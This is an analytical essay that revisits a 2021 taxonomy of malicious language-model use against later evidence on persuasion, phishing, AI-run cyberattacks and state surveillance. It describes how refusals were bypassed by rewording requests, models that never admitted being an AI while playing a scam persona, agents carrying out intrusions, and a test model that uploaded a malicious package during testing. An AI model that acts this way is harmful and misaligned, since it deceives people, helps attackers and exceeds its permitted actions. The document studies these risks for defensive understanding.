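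More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. In conversations about policy, Gemini used manipulative cues more than three times as often when told to, but did not change more minds. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with a changed view, while those in which Gemini disparaged other groups were more likely to. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

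The comparison with cards gives the 2021 argument limited support. It shows that a model can shift views and sometimes behaviour, but a conversation differs from a card in many ways, and much of the effect may be ordinary persuasion. The study also had no human persuaders, though Akbulut and colleagues cited other experiments in which models persuaded people better than humans who were paid to succeed. The study did not test the simulation method, because Gemini did not practise on a simulation of anyone.

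### Does it help to know the target?

Simulation is worthwhile only if a message tailored to one person works better than a good message for everyone, and research on this conflicts. Akbulut and colleagues report that Matz and colleagues (2024) found AI messages significantly more persuasive when tailored to a reader's psychological profile. In large experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation had only small effects and that the number of facts in the model's argument mattered more. The two studies defined personalisation differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

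If Hackenburg's team is right, the 2021 worry about microtargeting focused on the wrong feature of these models. A campaign would gain little by simulating each voter and could give everyone the same well-informed, persuasive chatbot. This is hardly reassuring, because a propagandist wouldn't need anyone's private data. The small effects of personalising messages can also matter in a close election if doing so costs almost nothing.

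The phishing experiments seem to point the other way, but personal details serve a different purpose in them. A scam email has to look as though it was meant for the reader, but it doesn't have to change the reader's political opinions. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, about 40% of the people who explained their reaction to an AI-written email said its personal content made them trust it. It is quite possible that personalisation is very useful to swindlers but not very useful to campaigns, though the 2021 entry treats the two together.

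### Refusals are easy to get around

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which could in principle stop much of this. But when most models refused to write a phishing email for Heiding and colleagues, the researchers got one by asking for an "email" instead. The models never refused to research a target. A good phishing email may contain nothing that an honest email would not, so a model that refused to write it would also have to refuse requests from recruiters and conference organisers. Weidinger's team had foreseen this difficulty with their example of the email in a journalist's voice.

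Gressel and colleagues, who studied romance scams, also tested whether models would admit to being an AI. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the instructions they had written for their fake friend, then asked in five different ways whether they were talking to a machine. They asked each question 20 times per model and got no admissions. They reported this to the companies in August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

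Better refusals would still not prevent misuse of open-weight models, which criminals can retrain. Czybik and colleagues retrained their own small models after these wrote poorly structured emails. For training examples, they had GPT-4o, a commercial model with safeguards, write phishing emails to invented people. The retrained model then ran on a single graphics card, where no company could see what it was writing.

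## Code for cyberattacks, and surveillance and censorship

Language models in 2021 could suggest a few lines of code, but a programmer usually had to correct the code before it ran properly. Weidinger and colleagues expected future tools to write simple working programs with less and less correction. Criminals could then use these tools to make malware, software designed to damage or break into computers. As with disinformation, the main expected gain was cheaper labour.

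Weidinger's team had little evidence that language models could help write code for cyberattacks. They cited a warning from OpenAI that tools like Codex, its model behind an early coding assistant, might make polymorphic malware cheaper to produce. Such malware keeps changing its form so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. The team also cited a 2021 study by Ranade and colleagues, in which security analysts believed fake threat reports written by GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3. An attacker might use such reports to waste defenders' time, but the study isn't evidence that a model can write an attack.

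The entry gave no example of its other concern, code for autonomous weapons. Companies now treat weapons as a problem separate from cyberattacks. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists cyber operations, conventional weapons and biological misuse as different areas.

### From writing code to carrying out the attack

Weidinger and colleagues imagined a model that would write a program for a criminal to use. By 2025, criminals were also using models as agents to break into computer systems, giving the models tools and letting them carry out many steps with little human direction.

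Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The thefts may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for weak points, helped extract the data and analysed victims' finances to work out how much each could pay. The criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000, but Anthropic did not report how many victims paid. It concluded that one person with AI can have the impact of a criminal team.

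Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

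The 80 to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not of the harm, and a state-sponsored group can probably find hackers to do much of the same work by hand. People also had to check Claude's results, because it reported stealing passwords that turned out not to work and presented public information as important discoveries. The clearest gain was in scale, since someone who spends ten minutes on four hours of Claude's work could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once.

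In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that government-backed hackers were using Google's Gemini models to write code and research their targets, but had not gained any breakthrough capabilities. The May edition described the first "zero-day" exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one got around the second step of a two-step login, though an attacker still needed a valid password. Google inferred the use of AI from the code's textbook formatting and invented severity score. Google warned the software's maker, and this may have prevented a planned mass attack.

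Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that by November, Google had found attackers using a system that exploited flaws with no human input. Fixes for those flaws already existed, so the system threatened organisations that had not yet installed them.

The warning about polymorphic malware also came true. Google's May report described malware that requests new code from Gemini to avoid detection, although much of this was still experimental. Other malware, aimed at Ukrainian organisations, contained filler code that a model had written to make it look harmless, including 32 checks for daylight saving time in one program. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a Russian espionage group had gone further. Its agents watched for security products that detected the group's malware, then rebuilt the malware until those products no longer detected it.

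### How much did the models add?

Anthropic tried to assess marginal uplift in its September report, but nobody can observe the same attacker working without AI, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable. Its judgments about speed and scale are therefore informed estimates.

The best evidence of added danger is that fairly junior people are now doing advanced work. One group in Changsha, China, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and ran an automated search for unknown flaws. Part of that search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, though some may not be real. The students were not complete novices, since one had been an intern at a security company. But Anthropic thought that campaigns like those in its report would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level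 Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google has reached a similar view.

Cyberattacks barely appeared in the press reports that Marchal's team collected up to March 2024, but Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of those accounts had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

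Banning accounts also has limits. Anthropic described a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen access keys. Requests made with a stolen key appear to the company to come from the customer who owns it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks, which would take professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely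 complete beginner-level tasks.

Some sceptics thought that Anthropic was exaggerating. In its review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the independent research group Epoch AI separated finding a flaw in software from exploiting one that someone has already found, two skills that the debate had mixed together. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

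The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, a heavily checked program that moves data between computers, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch AI thought its practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and identifying more accurately which flaws were serious.

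Defenders have gained a lot from these models. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual five to ten a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 25 in January 2026 to 423 in April, according to 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. Fixes had already risen to about 65 a month with an older Claude model, so Mythos Preview does not account for the whole increase.

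Kapoor's team assumed in 2024 that defenders' gains would keep pace with attackers', but this remains uncertain. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start. But finding a flaw protects people only once someone has written a fix and users have installed it, and the November attacks exploited that delay. Epoch AI expected wide access to such models to force everyone to install fixes much faster. This is easy enough for a browser that updates itself, but a hospital with old equipment may take months.

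### When nobody meant any harm

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one case in which testers told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation but had accidentally left it connected to the internet. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. This was not malicious use under the taxonomy's 2021 definition, which depends on a person's intent, and none of the taxonomy's other five areas covers a model that attacks computers without anyone wanting it to.

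### Surveillance: a cheaper way to read everything

A government that wants to find its critics online has to go through an enormous amount of text. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that a language model can classify text when given only a few examples. An official could give it some posts that criticise the government and use it to look for more, which would require far fewer analysts.

Their evidence came from a legitimate use of the same ability. Social networks were using language models to find hate speech, and these models detected up to 95% of the hate speech that the networks removed. The figure leaves out hate speech that stayed up, which nobody counted, but it showed that the method worked on a very large scale.

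A censor can also tolerate more mistakes than a social network can. Suppose that one post in a thousand criticises the government and a classifier is right about 95% of both critical and harmless posts. Out of a million posts, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 critical ones, along with about 50,000 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the flagged posts would be critical, so the classifier would be far too inaccurate for deleting posts automatically. But analysts would have to read only about 51,000 posts instead of a million, and a government willing to punish innocent people could act on the flags without reading the posts.

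Weidinger's team also worried about self-censorship. People who expect the government to read their posts may stop writing critical ones, even if the classifier is poor, as long as they believe it works. Censored text can then end up in the training data of later models.

### What has come to light

In *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (2025), Charles Rollet of TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a system that used a language model to flag sensitive content. The examples covered complaints about corrupt police, rural poverty, and political satire. This closely matches the prediction in the 2021 entry, although it is not known who built the system or how widely it was used. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The party's AI* (2025) described a wider Chinese effort, in which researchers develop models to monitor minority languages such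 as Uyghur and Tibetan, and large technology companies sell AI moderation tools to other firms.

American companies have found users doing similar work on their services. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help debug and promote a tool for monitoring posts about protests in Western countries. That October, it reported banning another user who had sought help planning a system to track Uyghurs' travel.

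Anthropic gave the most detailed account in September 2026. An Iranian unit had used Claude in an analysis of about 155,000 tweets that singled out 39 opposition accounts. In China, an intelligence operation that once employed many teams of analysts had shrunk to one office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Most of these operations targeted the same dissidents and minorities that their governments had long pursued. The main change was that they needed far fewer people, as Weidinger and colleagues had expected.

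Weidinger and her coauthors had not expected models to build the surveillance systems as well. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to design a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. Claude wrote software for the platform but did not read the intercepted messages. The finished platform uses models that run on local computers, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down.

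Claude refused some requests, but not consistently. It turned down one Chinese user's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, then helped when the user rephrased it. The resulting report named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. Claude also refused explicit requests from Iranian users to profile people, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for software to do the profiling. A tool that collects social media posts looks much the same whether it is for a marketing firm or a secret police force.

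All these cases became known through a leak, published material or an American company checking its own accounts. A government with capable engineers can avoid such checks by running an open-weight model on its own machines. The known cases therefore probably make up a small part of the total and involve unusually careless users. They also cannot show how many people have started to censor themselves.

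### Who decides what is "illegitimate"?

The 2021 entry covers "illegitimate" surveillance and censorship but does not define "illegitimate". The general definition of malicious use doesn't help much, because a police officer who monitors dissidents may sincerely believe that this protects the public. Legality is not a reliable test either, because a government that writes its own censorship laws can make almost any monitoring legal. The platform in Mali would fail that test even under local law, though, since it was designed to get around a legal requirement for court orders.

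The problem also arises outside authoritarian states. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance, which it called illegal, and that a private company should not dictate how the military operates. It later declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

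The Pentagon's argument is somewhat persuasive, since voters can replace a government but not the management of an AI company. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The 2021 entry could well cover this use if "illegitimate" means an unjustified intrusion on privacy or political freedom, but it would not if the word means illegal.
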